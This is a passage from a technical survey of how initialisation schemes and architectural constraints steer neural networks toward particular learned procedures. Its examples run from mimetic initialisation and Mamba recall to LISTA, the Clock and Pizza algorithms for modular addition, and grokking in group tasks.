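so the comparison depends only on how far apart two patches are, and nearby patches score highest. Every patch therefore starts out attending mainly to itself and its neighbours. Because the value-projection product is negative, the layer then subtracts part of this local average from the patch.

On CIFAR-10, mimetic initialisation raised accuracy by about 3 to 8 percentage points across ten network shapes. Changing parts of the recipe showed which of them mattered:

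| Start | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Mimetic initialisation | 91.4% |
| Attention weights and position codes copied from an ImageNet-trained network | 91.2% |
| Mimetic, but with a positive value-projection product | 89.7% |
| Mimetic, but with random position codes | 88.7% |
| Ordinary attention weights with sine and cosine position codes | 87.4% |

Random position codes are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they give neighbours no advantage. The formula did as well as copying the trained attention weights, which suggests that those weights are useful as a start mostly because of this simple pattern. ConViT's gated attention, which starts as a convolution, reached 90.8% in the same setting.

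Mimetic initialisation improved ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 and 4.1 points in two 150-epoch runs, but by only about half a point with a different, 300-epoch training recipe. Better training can apparently provide much of the same benefit. Vision transformers initialised with the method in *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) were more accurate on ImageNet than those with mimetic initialisation and needed fewer epochs. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) extends mimetic initialisation beyond attention.

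The pattern only partly survives training. After training on CIFAR-10, the early layers of Trockman and Kolter's network had attention patterns like those of the ImageNet-trained network, but the later layers more closely resembled those of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from ordinary starting weights. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) compares one first-layer head before and after training. Training erased the patterns written into the query and key weights, but a "logical mask" that started with a closely matched pattern preserved it better.

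### A Mamba layer that starts as attention

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At each step it fades the old memory $h$, adds something from the new token $x$ and reads out a result $y$:

$h_{t+1} = A_t h_t + B_t x_t \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$

Mamba is poor at copying a string it has just read. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, suspected that its memory was large enough but that training failed to make good use of it. Another explanation is that the memory is too small.

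They started from the observation that token $j$ affects the output at a later position $i$ with weight

$C_i \,(A_{j+1} A_{j+2} \cdots A_i)\, B_j$

If every $A$ is 0.9, the product in brackets is about 0.005 after 50 steps, so the token has almost no effect on the output. If every $A$ is 1, the weight is $C_iB_j$. Since Mamba computes $C_i$ from token $i$ and $B_j$ from token $j$, they act like a query and a key. The layer then performs linear attention, which is attention without the step that turns scores into percentages.

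Trockman and colleagues therefore started $A$ close to 1. They also tried setting Mamba's step size to about 1, making the product of the matrices behind $C$ and $B$ close to the identity, and initializing the layer's small convolution to leave its input unchanged. They tested all sixteen combinations of these four changes on copying, with ten random seeds each. In the original Mamba, only the change to $A$ clearly helped. In Mamba 2, it worked best when combined with the changes to the matrix product and the convolution, and many of these runs reached 100% accuracy.

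With the new starting weights, a four-layer Mamba learned within a few hundred steps to copy strings twice as long as those in its training data with reasonable accuracy. Earlier work had reported that this took tens of thousands of steps. A Mamba 2 with a state size of 32 and the new starting weights generalised about as well as one with a state size of 512 and the default weights. The longest strings it could learn to copy grew from under 1,000 tokens to around 4,000. On a recall task, where the network reads pairs such as "a1 b2 c3" and must then answer "3" when given "c", the limit rose from about 900 tokens to at least 1,800. So the default networks had unused capacity, and much of the difficulty was in finding a good solution during training.

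Trockman and colleagues tested whether the trained layer was still linear attention by replacing it with linear attention of the same size. The replacement came fairly close but generalised somewhat worse to longer strings. Enlarging the linear attention from 32 dimensions to 1,024 barely helped, whereas increasing Mamba's state size from 32 to 64 helped substantially. Mamba's attention pattern also looked sharper. They concluded that the trained layer performs a related nonlinear operation that suits copying better than linear attention does.

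This evidence comes from accuracy and attention patterns, so it shows that the layer moved beyond its initialization but not exactly what it computes. The layer clearly resembles attention on copying, but less clearly on recall and sorting. However, some layers of a large Mamba trained on ordinary text had the same features, a slowly fading memory and matching $C$ and $B$ weights, and these layers made especially good starting weights for copying. The initialization seems to supply something that Mamba can also learn from enough text.

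### Proofs that start with most weights at zero

Some proofs about training also rely on a partly specified start. They concern in-context learning, in which a transformer learns from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Earlier work had constructed an attention layer that does this by running a step of gradient descent on those examples. Gradient descent is then both the target procedure inside the network and the method that trains it.

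Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, studied a transformer with one linear attention layer. Its input contains $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the dot product of $x_i$ with a hidden vector of $d$ numbers, and the transformer has to find the hidden vector. It writes out a series of guesses $w$, each computed from the one before:

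$w_{\text{new}} = w - \dfrac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (x_i \cdot w - y_i)\,x_i$

In the construction, one matrix computes the errors $x_i \cdot w - y_i$, and another multiplies each $x_i$ by its error and by $-\eta$. Suppose the hidden vector is the single number 2 and the only example is $x = 1$, $y = 2$. With $\eta = 0.4$, the guesses are 0, 0.8, 1.28 and so on, and the error shrinks by 40% each time. If this transformer doesn't write down its guesses, it can do no better than a single step.

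With $d = 10$, the two matrices have 968 weights, but the construction uses only two blocks of 100 and one single weight. The proof assumes the other 767 start at exactly zero. For normally distributed examples, their gradient is then also zero, so they never change. The single weight stays fixed at −1. The two blocks must start symmetric, with the right signs and the same eigenvectors (the directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks). These conditions reduce the problem to $2d$ numbers that evolve almost independently. Huang and colleagues proved that training brings these numbers close to their values in the construction. The remaining error is small and shrinks as $d$ grows, provided the numbers of examples and written guesses also grow suitably.

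Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, made a stronger assumption about the starting weights and found that the result still depends on the data. Their transformer predicts the next vector in a sequence where each step multiplies every entry by its own fixed complex number of magnitude 1. The construction estimates these numbers with one step of gradient descent, then uses them to predict the next vector.

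The transformer starts with one block set to $a$ times the identity, another set to $b$ times the identity, and everything else set to zero. If the entries of the first vector are independent, with mean zero and finite moments, only $a$ and $b$ change during training. The loss then has the same shape as in the two-weight product network, and training brings $ab$ to a fixed value. The trained transformer performs exactly the expected step of gradient descent.

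If the first vector always consists of ones, the weights outside the diagonals of the two blocks have a non-zero gradient at the construction, so training cannot end there. Zheng and colleagues proved that the trained network does not run ordinary gradient descent on the examples. In simulations, the two blocks filled up but kept strong diagonals, which suggests that the network takes a modified step that treats directions differently. When they blocked the unwanted gradients throughout training, the network reached the construction.

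Reaching the construction does not guarantee good predictions either, because the network then runs just one step of the target procedure, which is not enough for some data. If the first vector's entries are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, training on long sequences sets $ab$ to $1/(5\sigma^2)$. Given a long context, the prediction for an entry is the correct value times $ab$ times the square of that entry's starting size. The square averages $\sigma^2$, so the predictions are on average a fifth of what they should be.

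A proof with zeroed blocks gives little information about ordinary random starts, because it shows that training cannot leave the chosen set of weights but not that training from outside would enter it. In the product network, for example, weights that start at $(0.5, -0.5)$ stay exactly opposite and shrink towards the saddle point at $(0, 0)$, so a proof restricted to opposite weights would show that training ends there. But from $(0.5, -0.49)$, training eventually moves away from the saddle point and finds a perfect solution.

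The evidence about random starts therefore comes from simulations. With $d = 10$, Huang and colleagues' transformer reached the construction from random weights, up to a rescaling that leaves its output unchanged. With five entries per vector, Zheng and colleagues found the same diagonal structure from small random weights, but with unequal numbers along the diagonals. The trained model's predictions had the same accuracy as from the special start, whether that accuracy was high or low. Both results are encouraging, but they concern single attention layers without the usual softmax, and Huang and colleagues' training data also included every intermediate guess.

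### The size of random weights

A completely random start can also favour a procedure through the size of its weights. The ResNet experiments showed that training can erase the effect of this starting size on accuracy. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether it changes the rule a network learns.

Four tokens stand for operations: 1 means "add 5", 2 means "add 1", 3 means "subtract 2" and 4 means "subtract 8". Each input contains a number followed by two of these tokens, along with irrelevant numbers. For the number 50 followed by 1 and 2, the answer is 56. Of the 16 ordered pairs of operations, 14 have correct labels in the training data. The pair (3, 4) is deliberately mislabelled as subtracting 6 instead of 10, and the pair (4, 3) is missing.

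The pair (4, 3) tests which solution the network has learned. A network that has learned the four operations and combines them should subtract 10, while one that treats (4, 3) as the same pair as (3, 4) should subtract 6. Zhang and colleagues call the first solution reasoning and the second memorising. The label "memorising" is a little unfair, since all four operations are additions or subtractions, whose order doesn't matter. The rule "ignore the order" also has no exceptions in the training data, whereas the reasoning network has to store (3, 4) as an exception.

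They drew each starting weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation

$d_{\text{in}}^{-\gamma}$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer. With 400 inputs, this is 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 0.008 for $\gamma = 0.8$. Large weights led to the memorising answer, with nearly 100% accuracy in part of the range, while small weights favoured the reasoning answer. Deep networks with still larger weights failed even on pairs from the training data. GPT-2 showed a similar trend. In the main experiment Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates for each scale and depth, took the best accuracy for each answer separately, and averaged over three seeds. Their results therefore show what each scale can produce at a favourable learning rate, not what any one run will do.

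The two kinds of network also differed internally. In a two-layer memorising network, the first layer combined the two operation tokens and the second brought in the number. In a reasoning network, the first layer sent the number to each operation token separately, and the second combined the results. Subtracting 2 twice from 36 and adding 1 twice to 30 both give 32, and only the reasoning network represented these two cases by nearly parallel vectors. These differences are better evidence of different procedures than the answers alone, although the evidence does not include interventions on the internal values.

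On three more realistic benchmarks for language and logic, small starting weights with strong weight decay generalised better than large weights with weak decay. On one of them, COGS, both settings scored above 99% on familiar kinds of sentence but differed considerably on unfamiliar kinds. Weight decay in these experiments reinforces the starting scale instead of erasing it. Because the comparisons changed both together, the separate contribution of the starting scale is unknown.

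*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) again found that small starting weights and strong weight decay favour reasoning, but it also reports that they may weaken memorisation. Its analysis of mechanisms covers only small models and artificial data. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) reports that the same two settings consistently improve language models across a range of model and data sizes. In one comparison of 180-million-parameter models trained on 40 billion tokens, the model with the smallest starting weights correctly supplied a plaintiff's name from the case title. Better predictions of this kind don't show that the model uses a particular reasoning procedure.

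### Why small weights learn simple components first

Zhang and colleagues suggest that small starting weights favour reasoning over memorising because reasoning needs fewer parts. The reasoning network must learn four operations, while the memorising network must learn ten pairs, even when it ignores their order. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why training from small weights tends to add parts one at a time.

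Take a two-layer linear network whose weights are all close to zero. At first its output is negligible, so the error hardly changes and each component of the task grows exponentially, at a rate $s$ that depends on how strongly it shows up in the data. Suppose that two components start at size $\epsilon$ and grow at rates $s_1$ and $s_2$. When the faster one reaches 1, the slower one has reached

$\epsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}$

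Suppose two components both start at size $\epsilon$ and grow exponentially, the first twice as fast as the second. When the first reaches 1, the second is at about 0.03 if $\epsilon = 0.001$, but at 0.32 if $\epsilon = 0.1$. With large starting weights, the components therefore grow together, while with small ones the network learns the stronger component almost alone. It then stays near a saddle point, where the loss hardly falls, until the next component has grown.

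In simplified attention layers, the head whose starting weights happen to put it ahead grows fastest, and the others stay small for a while. "Simple" in this theory means needing few neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads. The detailed analysis covers two-layer networks and is partly heuristic, so applying it to the four operations is plausible but not proven.

Small starting weights help steer a network towards a target procedure only if that procedure is simple in the relevant sense. Otherwise the network can learn a procedure that is too simple, such as the unigram solution that Makkuva and colleagues' transformers reached.

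### A start learned from artificial data

A designer can also obtain starting weights by training on artificial data that require a useful type of computation. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. They call this stage pre-pre-training because it comes before the usual pre-training on text.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. Lee and colleagues used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell. A small neural network with random, fixed weights sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Every training sequence has a new rule, so the language model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict what comes next. Lee and colleagues kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink below half their size,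 which removed the most repetitive ones.

They trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences, replaced the layers that read and write tokens, and then trained the whole model on text. On web text, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token) was 13.82 with the new start and 14.66 with an ordinary one. The same amount of pre-pre-training on ordinary text gave no improvement, and about ten times as much still gave worse results than pre-pre-training on the automata. The advantage persisted in a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens. Gains on reasoning tests were smaller. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

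Most of the benefit came through the attention layers. Resetting them to random weights before the text training did the most harm, whereas resetting the MLP layers helped on web text. Lee and colleagues also looked for heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it. Such heads are a common building block of in-context learning. They set the detection threshold so that about 1% of heads in random networks would pass. After training on automata, 22 times as many did.

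After training on text, models with an ordinary start attended broadly in their early layers and more locally in later ones, while models that had started with automata did roughly the opposite. This shows that the start had a lasting effect on how the models move information, but not that the models that started with automata still infer rules as they did for the grids.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a simpler start could give the same benefit, using models with 400 million parameters:

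| Start | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 17.83 |
| Mimetic initialisation | 17.81 |
| Random weights with simple statistics copied from the automata-trained model | 17.77 |
| Training on automata | 16.32 |

Mimetic initialisation recovered only about 1% of the improvement, and the copied statistics recovered about 4%. The useful part of the automata-trained weights must therefore be more detailed structure, which the designer did not write and cannot get from a formula.

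The comparison may be somewhat unfair to mimetic initialisation. Lee and colleagues tried several strengths but kept the signs that Trockman and Kolter found in vision models. Trockman and Kolter found a weaker pattern in language models, often with the opposite signs. Mimetic initialisation also relies on adding sine and cosine position codes to the input, while the Llama-type models that Lee and colleagues used normally encode position by rotating the queries and keys. A version designed for such models might recover more.

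## Architectures and intermediate targets that favour one procedure

A designer can choose an architecture that makes rival procedures awkward or impossible. This restriction lasts throughout training, which can move the starting weights away from the designer's procedure but cannot add a connection that the architecture lacks. The designer can also supply intermediate targets, which penalise the network for reaching the right answer by the wrong steps. Both methods do harm if the designer has picked a poor procedure, because they leave the network less freedom to find a better one.

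### An algorithm laid out as layers

Some algorithms already look like neural networks. One of them solves sparse coding, the problem of explaining a short list of measurements $b$ by a few causes out of many:

$b = Ax^* + \text{noise}$

The matrix $A$ is known and has far more columns than rows. The signal $x^*$ is unknown, but most of its entries are zero. Many signals fit the measurements, so the usual approach looks for one that fits well and is also small, by minimising

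$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert b - Ax \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, improves a guess $x^k$ in two steps. The first is a gradient step on the squared error, which adds $\tfrac{1}{L}A^\top(b - Ax^k)$ to the guess. $L$ is usually the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$, which is the largest curvature of the squared error, so the step is short enough to be stable. The second step is a soft threshold $\eta_\theta$, which moves every entry towards zero by $\theta = \lambda/L$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Together they give

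$x^{k+1} = \eta_{\lambda/L}\!\left(x^k + \tfrac{1}{L}A^\top(b - Ax^k)\right)$

Multiplying out the bracket turns this into

$x^{k+1} = \eta_\theta(W_1 b + W_2 x^k), \qquad W_1 = \tfrac{1}{L}A^\top, \quad W_2 = I - \tfrac{1}{L}A^\top A$

This is a neural network layer with the soft threshold in place of the ReLU. Sixteen iterations make a 16-layer network in which every layer also receives $b$. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learned ISTA, or LISTA, which unrolls ISTA into such a network and then trains $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ separately in each layer. If these parameters are initialised with the formulas above, the untrained network runs ISTA exactly.

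A small case shows what training could improve. Let the columns of $A$ be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which makes $L = 2$. The signal (0, 0, 1) produces the measurements (0.6, 0.8). So does (0.6, 0.8, 0), but its entries add up to 1.4 instead of 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, ISTA makes these guesses:

| Iteration | Guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.20, 0.30, 0.40) |
| 2 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.42) |
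| 10 | (0.08, 0.17, 0.58) |
| Limit | (0, 0, 0.80) |

ISTA settles on the right entry slowly, and its value converges to 0.8 rather than 1 because the threshold pulls the guess towards zero at every iteration. A smaller $\lambda$ would bring the limit closer to 1 but slow the algorithm further. LISTA avoids this trade-off because it can have a different threshold in each layer. After training, it typically needs 10 to 100 times fewer iterations than ISTA for the same accuracy.

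### Why the learned weights keep their form

Nothing in LISTA's training forces the weights to go on resembling ISTA's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, proved that they must do so in one respect if the network is to work. If the output of layer $k$ approaches the true signal as $k$ grows, then

$W_2^k - (I - W_1^k A) \to 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta^k \to 0$

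ISTA's own weights satisfy the first relation exactly. Putting $W_2 = I - W_1A$ into the layer gives

$x^{k+1} = \eta_{\theta^k}\!\left(x^k + W_1^k(b - Ax^k)\right)$

Late layers must therefore keep the central step of ISTA, which computes the difference between the actual measurements and those the current guess would produce, then uses it to correct the guess. The theorem leaves $W_1$ free, so the learned correction can differ from ISTA's.

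The proof looks at what a late layer does to a guess that is already almost right. Without noise, $b = Ax^*$, so the layer computes $\eta_\theta(W_1Ax^* + W_2x^*)$, and the result has to be close to $x^*$ again. On the non-zero entries of the signal, this requires that

$(I - W_2 - W_1A)\,x^* \approx -\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(x^*)$

Doubling the signal doubles the left side and leaves the right side unchanged. The two sides can match for both the original and the doubled signal only if they are close to zero, so the threshold and the matrix's effect on the signal must both vanish. The allowed signals include every choice of two non-zero entries, and together they test every entry of the matrix.

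The theorem assumes no noise, a first guess of zero, and signals with bounded entries, at most $s$ of which are non-zero, where $s$ is at least 2. It also requires that the weights $W_2^k$ stay bounded and that the network converge uniformly, meaning that a given depth guarantees a given accuracy for all allowed signals. The result concerns an infinite sequence of layers, so it does not fix the weights of any particular layer in a finite network. It also does not show that gradient descent will find a convergent network.

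Chen and colleagues therefore checked a trained 16-layer network, which recovered signals with 500 entries, about a tenth of them non-zero, from 250 noiseless measurements. Both the threshold and the gap between $W_2$ and $I - W_1A$ fell towards zero in the later layers, although the training did not require this.

They then built the relation into the architecture, which cut the free parameters in each layer from 375,001 to 125,001. The final accuracy stayed the same, and the intermediate layers became more accurate. They also proved that, for sufficiently sparse signals and no noise, some choice of weights keeps the coupled network's error below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor with each layer. ISTA's general guarantee is only that its error falls in proportion to $1/k$.

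The coupling is a disadvantage if the designer is wrong about $A$. Suppose the measurements come from another matrix $A'$. Even when the guess is exactly right, a coupled layer computes a discrepancy of $(A' - A)x^*$ and moves the guess away from $x^*$, unless $W_1$ maps that discrepancy to zero. An uncoupled layer could learn $W_2 = I - W_1A'$ instead.

Violating the sparsity assumption seems to do less damage. Small patches of natural images are only roughly sparse, and Chen and colleagues tested how well several networks reconstructed them from incomplete measurements. With 20% of the full number of measurements, the uncoupled LISTA scored 28.17 decibels (higher is better), a coupled version with a modified threshold scored 28.25, and Recon-Net, a deep network without ISTA's structure, scored 27.18. With 60%, the scores were 35.99, 36.39 and 32.44, in the same order.

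### Two ways to add on a clock face

Few tasks come with a theorem like this one. For modular addition, researchers instead discovered the rival procedures by examining trained networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. In the networks they analysed most closely, the embedding (the list of numbers that represents each input) places the number $a$ on a circle at

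$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \dfrac{2\pi k}{59}$

where the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies. The two procedures differ in what they do with the points, which is easiest to follow on an ordinary 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees.

The Clock procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours are 90 degrees. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock. The network holds coordinates and not angles, so it needs products:

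$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$

$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the correct one.

The Pizza procedure averages the two points. Their midpoint is

$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$

For 10 and 3, the midpoint is 0.26 from the centre, at 15 degrees. For 9 and 4, which have the same sum, it is the same distance from the centre in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices, which give the method its name.

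Doubling an angle does not require a product of the inputs, because

$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45 degrees and differ by at most about 0.17 in between. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as they did in the subtractive name network. Trained networks use more elaborate combinations of neurons than this formula. Zhong and colleagues established the doubling mostly by examining the layer's outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises this as treating the layer as a black box and tries to explain how its neurons perform the doubling.

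The final score in the Pizza procedure is

$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$

The first factor makes the procedure weak when two numbers lie opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Using several circles solves the problem, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles scored 100%.

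### Turning attention down

An attention layer can supply the products that the Clock needs, because it multiplies values from the input by attention weights that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that removes this ability gradually. If $M$ is the table of attention weights and $J$ is a table of ones, the network uses

$M' = \alpha M + (1 - \alpha) J$

The attention rate $\alpha$ is 1 for an ordinary transformer. When $\alpha$ is 0, every position receives the same unweighted sum of all positions, so the layer no longer multiplies one input by another.

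All these networks can reach perfect accuracy, so distinguishing the procedures requires other measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the two input embeddings. The Pizza depends only on their sum, so the two responses are the same. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza because the difference largely determines the score. For instance, on the 12-hour clock, the first factor is 0.26 for 10 + 3 but 0.97 for 1 + 0.

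| Measure | Network with $\alpha = 0$ (Pizza) | Network with $\alpha = 1$ (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

With only one circle left in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have wrongly concluded that the network used the Clock algorithm.

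Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers of width 128 with randomly chosen attention rates. Low rates led to the Pizza and high rates to the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved to higher attention rates. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but helps attention little, because each attention weight is still a single number.

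The setting makes one procedure more likely but does not guarantee it. After several tries at width 1,024, one network with ordinary attention ran the Pizza. Another such network showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training and lost it later. Some networks had intermediate values on the two measures. Zhong and colleagues think these networks may be hybrids that treat some circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

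The boundary also applies only to networks whose embeddings form circles. Such networks made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out the procedures these networks used. In one-layer networks without attention, the small change of placing the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them made circles much less common.

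Setting $\alpha$ to 0 therefore removes the Clock's usual source of products but doesn't ensure that the network runs the Pizza. The Pizza is also weaker when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, which is a disadvantage if the Clock was the better target. Constant attention could do more harm on other tasks, because the network can no longer attend selectively to the positions that matter.

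### From clock faces to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way of undoing each. Another example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers can train networks on several groups to test whether a procedure is specific to one task.

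Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one procedure for all finite groups. It uses representation theory, in which each group element $a$ has a matrix $\rho(a)$ and combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. The Clock is the case where the group is the numbers on a circle and the matrices are rotations.

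Chughtai and colleagues examined networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four random seeds for each, and concluded that all the networks used this procedure. In the network they studied most closely, which was trained on permutations of five objects, the embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible directions, exactly the ones that belong to two representations. But a group has several representations, and networks that differed only in their seed used different ones, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, where networks share a family of procedures, and against strong universality, where they would also share the details.

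Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for rearrangements of five and six objects but reached a different conclusion about the procedure. They found neurons that test simple facts about the answer. One neuron adds a value for the first rearrangement to a value for the second, each of them −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The sum is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement has object 5 in first place. As in the subtractive name network, a second neuron computes the same sum with the opposite sign, so both neurons output zero only when the fact is true. Twenty-five tests of the form "object $i$ is in place $j$" are enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements of five objects.

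A set of rearrangements that share such a property is a coset, so Stander and colleagues call this a coset circuit. Two groups of researchers had described different procedures in the same kind of network, even though the mathematics of the task is fully known. If a designer targets "matrix multiplication" and finds the right directions in the embeddings, that does not prove the network uses it, because a coset circuit can use the same directions.

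### One description for both procedures

The dispute may depend partly on how much detail counts as part of the procedure. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare the two to programs that implement the same search method, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

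Their algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only number in both lists of candidates. Each list is a coset. The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no exact cosets of this kind, but McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones as sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles.

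On a circle of frequency 2, the number $a$ sits at position $2a$ modulo 59, so 58, 29, 0, 30 and 1 are neighbours, at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If a neuron that responds to this part of the circle is active, the answer is probably one of these five. On a circle of frequency 1, the neighbours of 0 are 58 and 1, so an active neuron that responds to the area around 0 is evidence against 29 and 30. Each further frequency rules out more candidates. McCracken and colleagues proved that, if the frequencies are random and the neurons follow sine waves, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest.

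The experiments covered networks with one to four layers, many settings, and both prime and composite moduli. In most networks, replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves did not reduce accuracy. Renumbering the inputs to account for frequency made neurons from Clock and Pizza networks look alike. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn the frequencies that produce them.

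The evidence is weaker for later layers of deep transformers, where many neurons need an extra term that depends directly on $a + b$. McCracken and colleagues also did not train networks on the many groups between modular addition and rearrangements. They conjecture a general pattern and take the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues as support for it.

The common description covers both networks, but Zhong and colleagues measured differences between them. A Pizza network has trouble with opposite numbers on each circle, while a Clock network does not. Whether steering has succeeded therefore depends on how the designer states the target. Both networks narrow down the answer with several frequencies, but only the Clock network multiplies the coordinates.

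### Limiting what the inputs can carry

An architecture can also favour a procedure by restricting the information that enters the network. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) did this for groups in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, computing the restriction from the task before training. Their main task was again to combine rearrangements of five objects. A network with ordinary starting weights fits all its training examples by about step 390 but gets new examples right only after a median of 64,050 steps. This late generalisation is called grokking.

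Each input is one of 120 elements, so an embedding can use up to 120 directions. The symmetry of the task singles out certain subspaces, one for each set of representations. To be useful, a subspace must distinguish all the elements and must contain its representations completely. The smallest subspaces that meet both conditions have 16 dimensions, and there are two of them. Jeong and colleagues projected the embeddings and the output weights onto one of these at every step:

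| Directions the network could use | Dimensions | Best training accuracy | Best test accuracy | Steps to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 100% | 100% | 64,050 |
| Computed subspace | 16 | 100% | 100% | 150 |
| Half of the computed subspace | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% | not reached |
| Random subspace | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% | not reached |

The restriction need not last throughout training. A network projected only once, at the start, needed 240 to 270 steps. Unrestricted networks also moved towards one of the two subspaces and ended with a median of 90.5% of their embedding in it.

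All 20 of these networks ended up in the same one of the two subspaces, but a small change to the starting weights was enough to produce the other solution, which also works. With random starting weights, each subspace holds about 13.3% of the embedding. When Jeong and colleagues raised the other subspace's starting share to 15%, three of ten networks ended up there, and at 18% all five networks did.

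A bad restriction can put a provable ceiling on a network's accuracy. Suppose the embedding shows only whether each rearrangement is even or odd, that is, whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The network can then tell whether the answer is even or odd, but 60 equally common answers remain, so its accuracy over all pairs can be at most 1/60, whatever the later layers look like. More training can correct poor starting weights, but it cannot raise this ceiling, because the architecture has removed the information needed to tell the 60 answers apart. Jeong and colleagues calculated such ceilings for 163 restricted configurations across 17 groups and four tasks, and no trained network exceeded the ceiling for its test set.

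The restriction determines what the hidden layer receives but not how the layer combines those inputs, so the network could still either multiply matrices or test for cosets. The method also needs a known group that acts directly on the task's inputs, and most tasks have no known group of this kind.

### Making every step discrete

Restrictions can also apply to a network's intermediate values. Networks that imitate step-by-step algorithms often fail on inputs larger than those in training because small errors build up over many steps. A conventional program avoids this by moving between a fixed set of states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built a network that is also restricted to a fixed set of states.

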